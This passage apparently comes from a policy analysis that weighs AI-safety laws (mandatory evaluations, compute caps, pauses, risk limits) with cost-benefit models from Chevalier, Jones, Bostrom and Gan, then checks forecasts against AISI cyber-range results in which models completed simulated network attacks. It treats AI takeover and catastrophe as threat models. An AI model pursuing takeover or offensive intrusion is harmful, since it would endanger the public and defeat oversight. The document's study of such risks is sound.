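In *Existential AI risk*, a comment published alongside Jones's chapter, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compares Jones's figures with what governments actually do about a similar danger. She accepts that society should invest significantly against the threat, but has doubts about using the value of a statistical life to decide how much. Regulators developed that measure for dangers such as car accidents, which do not threaten everyone at once. A country also gets most of the benefit from paying for safer roads, but would share the benefit of preventing extinction with the whole world.

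Asteroids pose a similar problem. By Chevalier's count, the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, including a successful test in 2022 that changed an asteroid's path. Her rough guess is that this halved the danger, lowering the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the American population by 12 in a million over ten years. Dividing a deliberately high cost of $3 billion by the expected lives saved gives about $750,000 per life. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones's model uses after allowing for the ten years before the risk arrives.

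Even with that generous cost, the estimate is probably too low. Nearly half of the danger Chevalier counts comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, not kill all 340 million Americans. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official figures.

Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the deaths, or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether the government is spending enough on such an unlikely event. The second seems more plausible, since in a 2023 poll 60 percent of Americans said watching for asteroids should be NASA's highest priority and only 9 percent said NASA should not do it. If so, the low spending is a failure to act on what people want and a bad guide to what a life is worth. Shulman and Thornley would say the same about American spending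 on catastrophes in general.

The law could still be worth its cost at the low value of life. At $750,000 per life, 34 million deaths are a loss of $25.5 trillion, and a 0.3 percent chance of that is an expected loss of about $77 billion. The $4 billion law would then have to remove 5 percent of the risk to break even, instead of 0.4 percent. The hypothetical mandate would meet that threshold if voluntary programmes collapsed, since it then added 10 percent, but not if they lasted, since it then added only 3 percent. If the probability were also a hundred times lower, the law would cost more than the entire expected loss, so no level of effectiveness would justify it.

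Chevalier also worries that countries will leave the work to each other. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States does, and other countries spend almost nothing. The example avoids part of this problem because it counts only American lives, so the law can be worthwhile for Americans even if nobody else contributes. But Chevalier warns that if the United States accepts costly limits on AI, other countries may respond by taking more risks. That would make the law less effective, though this is a stronger objection to a compute cap than to an evaluation that leaves a company free to keep building.

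### The trouble with cheap measures

Supporters of a law should be uneasy if it has to remove only 0.4 percent of a risk to justify its cost, because such a law sounds almost impossible to oppose. Suppose a legislator proposes a warning notice for the door of every data centre, at a total cost of $1 million. Against an expected loss of $1.02 trillion, the notices would pay for themselves if they removed a millionth of the risk, and nobody could prove that they wouldn't. The same argument would support thousands of other useless measures, which together would be expensive.

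The arithmetic is correct, but a loss this large makes the required effectiveness so small that the test is too easy to pass. It isn't enough to say that the true figure is probably higher. A defender of the law should be able to describe how it would stop a catastrophe of the size the calculation assumes. An evaluator who is good at finding models that help with fraud may prevent much crime without reducing the chance of 34 million deaths by even 0.4 percent. Whether a legislature should rely on expected value when a small probability multiplies an enormous loss is a separate question about decision rules.

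The law might also increase the risk, and because the potential loss is so large, even a small increase would count heavily against it. Evaluations can give false reassurance or take up the time of a company's best safety engineers. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a law lowers the risk by 1 percent and a 40 percent chance that it raises it by 1 percent. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.2 percent, which is worth about $2 billion, less than the law's $4 billion cost. The warning notices have no plausible effect on the risk in either direction, so there is no reason to assume they lower it by even a millionth.

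Mandatory evaluations are harder to justify when compared with a milder measure. Suppose that a reporting duty would cost $200 million over the four years and remove 2 percent of the risk, while mandatory evaluations would cost $4 billion and remove 3 percent. Both would easily break even at a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe. But evaluations would cost an extra $3.8 billion to remove one more percent of the risk. At that chance of catastrophe, removing the extra percent is worth $10.2 billion, so evaluations are still the better choice. If the chance is below about 0.11 percent, the legislature should pass only the reporting duty.

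## Is a compute cap worth the delay?

An evaluation law can work without delaying releases, but a compute cap makes developers wait by design. Its main drawback is that people receive benefits later than they otherwise would, which matters far more than the expense of enforcing the cap.

Suppose a cap delays a generation of AI systems by one year, and those systems would have been worth $500 billion a year to Americans. The expected loss in the evaluation example was $1.02 trillion, so the cap would have to remove about half of the risk to break even, compared with 0.4 percent for the evaluation law. If the delayed systems were worth only $50 billion a year, the cap would have to remove about 5 percent. The case for a cap therefore depends heavily on a forecast of how much the delayed systems would be worth.

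Whether a compute cap is worth the delay depends on two other forecasts. The first is safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. If developers build the same model a year later and know no more about controlling it, the cap has postponed the danger without reducing it. The second is how soon a developer outside the law will catch up, because the extra time runs out then.

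### Four ways to slow the frontier

In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four ways to pace development. The group calls the proposals tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models for customers. The Project presents this as a stopgap. It would be fairly easy to enforce, though companies might generate data for later training, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

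A milder version sets minimum shares, such as 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for capability research, which makes models stronger. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because much of the work is both. The Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the gains with its competitors. But companies may keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant. The Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

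Another option is to make companies wait at least, say, nine months after a model finishes training before they use it to help build the next one. This rule slows development most when AI is improving fastest, so someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development would expect to lose little by accepting it.

The Project would prefer a limit on risk, if a government could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could move quickly when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if these were less efficient. But the estimates would depend on judgment, so companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and officials could use higher ones to punish a company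 they disliked.

The pause and the minimum shares are compute caps because they limit the compute left for research. The lag and the risk limit delay development in other ways, so their defenders must also weigh the benefits against the delay.

A 1 percent monthly limit on the risk of catastrophe is very loose by the standards of other industries, as the Project admits. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent. If the limit slowed them down so that the same work took 30 months at the same monthly risk, the combined chance would be about 60 percent.

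### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive.

Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching then raises expected lifespan whenever:

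**(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33 percent. The two limits differ only because they assume different forecasts about medicine.

Both figures compare launching now with never launching, and a cap is a proposal to launch later. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk by a steady percentage each year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best wait is:

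**t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of death is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best waiting time is zero.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 95% |
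|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader spotted the misprint, and the formula confirms the higher figure.)

The waits are short at both ends of the table for different reasons. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But one person in 40 dies during that year, and four-fifths of them, or about 2 percent of everyone, would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal. At this rate of progress, it is worth waiting only until the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. If research removes 90 percent of the remaining risk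 each year, it is worth waiting until only 1 percent is left, but that takes less than two years even from a starting risk of 50 percent. If research removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls so slowly that it is worth launching at any risk below 69 percent. The longest waits are at rates in between, where the risk falls fast enough to justify waiting but still takes years to reach the level at which launching is worthwhile.

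Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people care 3 percent less about each year than the one before, the distant centuries count for little and the best waits get longer. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls back to zero.

The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year from the start. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population because most people are not yet old. With a death rate near the real one, the formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to roughly a decade. But if the risk today is only 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is zero at either death rate.

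The risk in Bostrom's formula is the risk if somebody launches superintelligence. It could be much higher than the median LEAP expert's estimate of 5 percent by 2100, because that estimate includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first four months or so, then at 25 percent a year for a year, and slowly after that. If the risk was 20 or 50 percent when the system was ready, the best pause before deploying it is 1.3 years. He advises going "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a compute cap that slows development today comes too early and would do less good than a pause near the end. Bostrom adds that his models alone don't support any particular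 policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong in ways the models leave out. People might decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one, or an exemption for national security might move the work into military programmes.

### Which people count, and who decides

Bostrom's choice to count only existing people drew the most criticism. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that this was one of several moral views worth working out, and that he would not necessarily endorse it all things considered. He also thought it was closer to how governments behave than a view that gives full weight to everyone who might live over future eons.

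He is right that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. But the critic made the good point that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether there are any. A politician who would never cut pensions to benefit people in the year 3000 would still think it terrible if no more children were born.

Even a little concern for future people changes the result. Another reader recalculated the case with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, assuming people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. The best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away, which reduced expected remaining life from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. Someone who gives future generations full weight could accept a much longer delay, and Bostrom himself argued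 in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view.

The case for evaluations didn't depend on future generations, but for a cap, whether to count them can decide the answer.

Existing people also care about more than how long they live. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but argues that it roughly cancels out because some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and some grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. Häggström points out that this argument again covers only people alive today.

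Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that the people who build superintelligence may act on it, because a patient who chooses surgery doesn't impose the risk on everyone else. Consent is also a problem for a compute cap, because a dying person who would gladly take the risk hasn't consented to the delay.

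The forecast of life extension is the weakest input. Bostrom said in the discussion that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. In his later models, where extra years gradually lose value, an immediate launch is not always best, even if people could live for a billion years. But the paper doesn't show how likely it is that superintelligence would extend life so far, or that everyone would receive the treatments. If only one person in ten received them, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77 percent, even though the other nine would have taken the risk without gaining any extra years.

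Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would make a long wait more attractive. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would affect his conclusions more than most of the factors he models. If specialized medical AI can deliver many of the cures, a cap on only the largest general-purpose models would delay much less of the benefit Bostrom expects.

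### Risking lives for wealth or for longer lives

Before his 2025 model of safety spending, Charles Jones published *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which models a planner choosing when to switch off AI. In the model, AI raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as it runs.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose also that people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Running AI for another year then brings a gain worth 10 percent of yearly consumption and an expected loss of 6 percent (1 percent of six times yearly consumption), so it is worth continuing. But as people get richer, another 10 percent does less for them, and a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times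 their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, they should run AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have accepted a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a risk of about 4 percent. Both cases make the same assumptions about AI, so the gap comes from a disagreement about how much good it does to make comfortable people richer.

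Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra possessions do. Someone who would accept only a 4 percent risk to become richer might accept almost 50 percent for a treatment that raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, by the same arithmetic as Bostrom's. A legislator who expects AI mainly to raise incomes therefore has a stronger case for a cap than one who expects it to cure cancer, even if they agree about the danger.

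In this version of the model, waiting doesn't make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden's 2024 extension of the model, adds safety progress during a pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

### What a year of safety research might buy

Bostrom assumes a rate of safety progress and calculates the best length of delay, but a legislature has to write the law without knowing that rate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks what a legislature can promise under that uncertainty.

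Gan models an AI company during what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The company doubles its compute every six months and uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Part of the danger comes from operating a powerful model, and grows with each month. The rest comes from each step up to a stronger model, however quickly the company takes it. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both parts of the danger.

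The law limits the monthly risk to about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, or 4.8 percent in total. It also doesn't allow any stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about that long to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so its danger would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If the company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so meeting the limit would take at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the law allows.

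The company can't spend all of that time on safety, because it also has to build the final model. Gan proposes that it first put all its compute into safety research for a year. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development schedule a year late with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. With this plan, the company can keep both promises even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan's central assumption. At that level, the total chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for the full-speed scenario under the central assumption.

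Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years in exchange for a large reduction in risk, but they would receive no services for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is low because AI becomes so much better and more plentiful that the later years account for most of the value. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling whatever the law requires, but a company with no paying customers for two and a half years would struggle to buy the chips. Either somebody else would have to pay for them or the plan would take longer. If the legislature knew that safety research was as productive as Gan's central assumption, the company could spend only 7.5 months learning, and the five-year loss would be 4.1 percent.

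Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research could provide part of a cap's benefit with smaller losses and without delaying new models. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), calculates the effect of moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly at the start, while capability research continues at its usual pace. Customers give up services worth about two months of the 18-month takeoff period. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower.

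### Which of Gan's inputs are judgments

As Gan acknowledges, none of these results is a forecast. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the three companies and the 12-month lead all come from the AI Futures Project, which offered its risk figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain. Gan chose other assumptions as illustrations, including how the company divides its compute and how quickly the returns from extra safety research diminish.

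The most important number, safety productivity, is also derived from one group's judgment. The Project guessed that a well-run limit on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce it, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this. If the Project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, safety research would look much less productive and a cap would look much worse.

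The starting risk is also disputed. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, while surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk is 5 percent and every model is proportionally less dangerous, roughly halving the danger would be enough to meet the same monthly limit. That would take about three months of research, but there would also be much less danger to remove.

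Gan's plan relies on early safety research still being useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete, the plan fails to achieve both of its promised results, even at the central level of productivity. This reliance on early research is also the main reason Gan's advice differs from Bostrom's. Gan's central case favours a pause at the start, because early knowledge protects everything that follows and the early models are not very dangerous to keep running. Bostrom favours a pause near the end, when researchers can study the real system. If Gan assumes that stronger models make safety research three times as productive and that half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to about month nine. Under these assumptions, pausing at all matters far more than the timing. Waiting until month nine lowers the remaining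 risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

### Why a law can't promise both safety and speed

If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the 57-fold reduction takes at least 34 months, even if the company does nothing else. The law allows only 30, so the company must either release a model more dangerous than the law permits or miss the deadline and risk being overtaken by a rival. Rearranging the work doesn't help, because the company needs the knowledge before it can build the final model. Both promises can be kept only if productivity is at least 57 percent of Gan's central figure, since below that the reduction takes more than 30 months.

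The general result doesn't depend on the Project's numbers. If the final model would exceed the risk limit without new safety knowledge, someone has to produce that knowledge before the deadline. If the legislature can't rule out that safety research is very unproductive, even a generous deadline might be missed. It can guarantee both the risk limit and the deadline only if it has good reason to believe that safety productivity is above some minimum, and it currently has no measurement to support that belief.

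A legislature without that evidence still has to choose which promise to keep. Minimum compute shares or a pause of fixed length settle the timetable, and people bear whatever danger remains. A risk limit settles the danger, and people wait as long as it takes. Supporters of a cap sometimes speak as if a year's delay would buy a known amount of safety, but a law that guarantees the year can't guarantee the safety. (A rule that adjusts the pace as evidence arrives avoids fixing everything in advance, but it still needs the evidence.)

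In Gan's model, a pause does harm if safety research achieves nothing, because existing AI systems stay in use for longer and nobody learns how to make the next one safer. A defender of a cap therefore needs evidence that safety research would make progress, as well as evidence of danger. Pessimism about AI is not enough, since someone who thinks the problem is nearly insoluble has little reason to expect much from one extra year.

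### When rivals catch up

Gan treats the 12-month lead as a fixed deadline, but it is also a forecast. The AI Futures Project puts China's leading developers four to eight months behind America's. It thinks they would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they would have fewer American model outputs and less new American research to learn from. The Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so a company that races ahead may also be helping its rival. A year spent improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead.

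A cap that lasts too long could increase the risk. Suppose an American company would build superintelligence with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and a year of safety research would lower this to 15 percent. A less careful rival would run a 30 percent risk. If the cap gives the rival a 40 percent chance of building it first, the overall risk is 21 percent (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 30), slightly higher than the 20 percent without a cap. The cap reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of building it first is below one in three. These figures are invented, but anyone who defends a national cap needs real estimates.

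An agreement between the United States and China would extend the deadline. The Project thinks it could add years, and potentially decades, while a cap imposed by the United States alone could add at most a year or so. Bostrom worries that a tightly enforced worldwide ban might become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere, and that a loosely enforced one would leave the work to the least cooperative states.

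A long cap also lets unused computing power accumulate. Bostrom and the Project both warn that developers could use it for a sudden and dangerous jump in capability once the cap ends. In Gan's plan this growth is an advantage, because it lets the company resume development with an eighth of its chips and keep the rest on safety. But that works only if the law still limits capability research after the pause. Otherwise, the company can put all its new compute into building stronger models.

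## Testing the conclusion against changed predictions

Anyone who defends a compute cap has to forecast the danger, the value of what the cap delays, the progress of safety research and the speed of foreign rivals. At least one of those forecasts will probably be wrong. Sensitivity analysis recalculates a result with different inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. It can show which mistakes would change the decision, but not which forecast is right.

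### Finding where the verdict flips

The analyst starts with a best guess for every input, changes them one at a time, and notes the value of each at which the net benefit falls to zero. Suppose the $4 billion evaluation law removes 3 percent of the risk of a catastrophe that has a 0.3 percent chance of happening by 2030. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1.02 trillion, so the law prevents about $31 billion of expected harm, for a net benefit of about $27 billion.

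The law's expected benefits would no longer exceed its cost if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.04 percent, if the law removes less than 0.4 percent of the risk, if the catastrophe would kill fewer than 4.4 million Americans (the best guess is 34 million), or if the law costs more than $31 billion. Each of these thresholds differs from the best guess by a factor of nearly eight. The factor is the same because the formula multiplies the other inputs together and compares the product with the cost.

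An error of that size is more likely in some inputs than in others. The value of a life is very unlikely to be eight times too high, since the official range is much narrower than that. The cost could be eight times too low, but only if the law delayed releases. The probability could easily be eight times too high, and nobody has measured the effectiveness. An analyst with limited time should focus on the probability and the effectiveness.

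Errors that would not change the conclusion individually can change it when combined. If the probability and the effectiveness are each a third of their best guesses, the benefit falls by a factor of nine, to $3.4 billion, and no longer covers the law's cost.

Now suppose that a one-year compute cap costs 1 percent of American GDP, or about $310 billion, and removes 20 percent of the same risk. It prevents $204 billion of expected harm, which is $106 billion less than it costs. But this conclusion would reverse if any one input were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. For example, the cap would be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe were 0.46 percent. On these guesses, the case for the evaluation law is much more secure than the case against the cap.

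| Chance of the catastrophe by 2030 | Expected loss | Share of the risk the $4 billion evaluation law must remove | Share the $310 billion cap must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $10.2 trillion | 0.04% | 3% |
| 0.3% | $1.02 trillion | 0.4% | 30% |
| 0.003% | $10.2 billion | 39% | More than all of it |

At the lowest probability, the cap costs 30 times the entire expected loss. Even if the cap removed all the risk, the probability would have to be above about 1 in 1,100 for the cap to break even.

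The $310 billion is an assumption, and counting only the first year's benefits would make such a figure too low. Suppose the delayed systems would add $50 billion to the economy in their first year, $100 billion in their second, and so on up to $300 billion in their sixth, and then level off. If they arrive a year late, each of those six years falls $50 billion short, for a total loss of $300 billion. Before discounting, a one-year delay therefore costs about one year of the benefit at its eventual level. The $310 billion is right if the delayed systems would eventually add about 1 percent of GDP a year.

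A forecast that ends in 2030 can also overstate the benefit of a one-year cap, because the cap would move some of the risk of a catastrophe into 2031. Only risk that the cap removes permanently should count towards the 30 percent.

### Danger and benefit rise together

The most common error in this kind of test is to treat AI's danger and benefits as independent. Faster progress increases the harm AI could do, but it also increases the value of the systems a cap would delay and makes a fixed compute threshold outdated sooner.

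*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given ability by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 22 months. The scenarios below assume half that pace for slow progress and double for rapid progress. The chances of catastrophe are the median LEAP expert's estimates, and the costs of delay are invented.

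| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $272 billion | $3.4 trillion |
| Cost of a one-year delay | $78 billion (0.25% of GDP) | $930 billion (3% of GDP) |
| Share of the risk the cap must remove | 29% | 27% |
| Share the $4 billion evaluation law must remove | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| Time until the 10²⁷ ability slips under the threshold | 3.7 years | 11 months |

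If the danger and the cost of delay are both taken from the same scenario, whether rapid or slow, the cap has to remove a little over a quarter of the risk to justify its cost. A supporter who combines the danger from the rapid scenario with the cost of delay from the slow one will conclude that the cap has to remove only 2 percent. An opponent who combines the danger from the slow scenario with the cost of delay from the rapid one will conclude that the cap costs more than three times the whole expected loss.

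Those two results are close only because the invented cost of delay rises about as fast as the danger. In reality, the two may be less closely linked. If a year's delay cost only $310 billion under rapid progress, the cap would have to remove 9 percent of the risk instead of 27. Someone who supports a cap because AI will soon be very dangerous should therefore explain why its value won't grow as fast as its danger. One possible answer is that AI might become expert at hacking well before it is much use in hospitals.

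Some of the value of AI progress is in lives saved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that LEAP experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If all of that improvement arrived a year late, the extra deaths by 2050 would total about 1.15 million, by the same arithmetic as for the delayed income. A 1 percent chance of losing 800 million people is an expected loss of 8 million, so a cap would have to remove about 14 percent of that risk to break even on lives lost to these three diseases alone. This figure is rough because a cap on the largest general-purpose models might hardly delay a malaria vaccine, and AI would presumably help with other diseases too.

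The LEAP answers show little sign that faster AI would also protect people from other disasters. If it did, delay would mean losing that benefit too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 under rapid progress and a 10 percent chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about 5 percent for everything else. Under slow progress, the AI risk is 2 percent and makes up roughly 30 percent of the total, so the remaining risk is again about 5 percent. Subtracting medians gives only an approximate result, so this comparison could miss a small protective effect.

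Rapid progress would probably make the evaluation law less effective. More dangerous models would fall below the threshold, and companies and governments would do more even without the law. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Suppose the law is 3 percent effective under slow progress but only 1 percent effective under rapid progress. Its net benefit would still be larger under rapid progress, at $30 billion compared with $4 billion, because the danger grows by a larger factor than the effectiveness shrinks.

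How much a cap would slow AI also depends on what is driving progress. Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In their model, developers lengthen the horizon by spending more compute on training and on experiments that produce better algorithms. Compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and they derive from this that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon. The horizon doubled every seven months in that period, so with compute growth halved, an eightfold increase would take 42 months instead of 21. When they include the work of human researchers, the horizon's growth falls by about 45 percent instead of half. They tested part of the model on two families of language models whose members differ in size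 but not in method. The fit was good, but they don't consider it decisive.

However, the model rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so fast that progress no longer depends on more compute. If that happened, a cap on training compute would slow AI much less, at a time when the danger was probably greatest.

### How far the forecasts have moved

LEAP asked its panel in the summer of 2025 how much AI would affect society by 2040, and repeated the question in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists used a ten-point scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely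 changed. Although the averages rose only slightly, 15 percent of participants raised their ratings by more than a point and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point.

That question was about AI's impact, so the change doesn't show how many years earlier the panel came to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). The eighth wave included a question about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100, and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The experts' answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, compared with the 50 percent that the median date alone suggests.

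Forecasts of particular abilities have been much less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd, a LEAP panelist, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

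| What was forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

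LEAP's experts did slightly better on the last of these than the researchers in the 2024 survey. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

Todd attributes some of these misses to uncertainty about which trend would continue. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace between the old one and the new one, but the new pace continued. Todd and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now, so not every forecast about AI is too low.

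The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had similar trouble keeping up with AI's hacking ability. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two models released in April then beat the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Over the four years of the hypothetical evaluation law, task length would grow 64-fold if it doubled every eight months and nearly 1,200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI warns against using its trend as a prediction, and its estimates for longer tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

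AISI also tests models on ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step network attack described earlier, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours, and notes that the network was weakly defended. The newer version later completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range that the earlier version had failed.

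AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168, and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

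The result probably overstates what a criminal could do today. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the same conditions didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol, so the jump between models is real.

### Which inputs the surprises change

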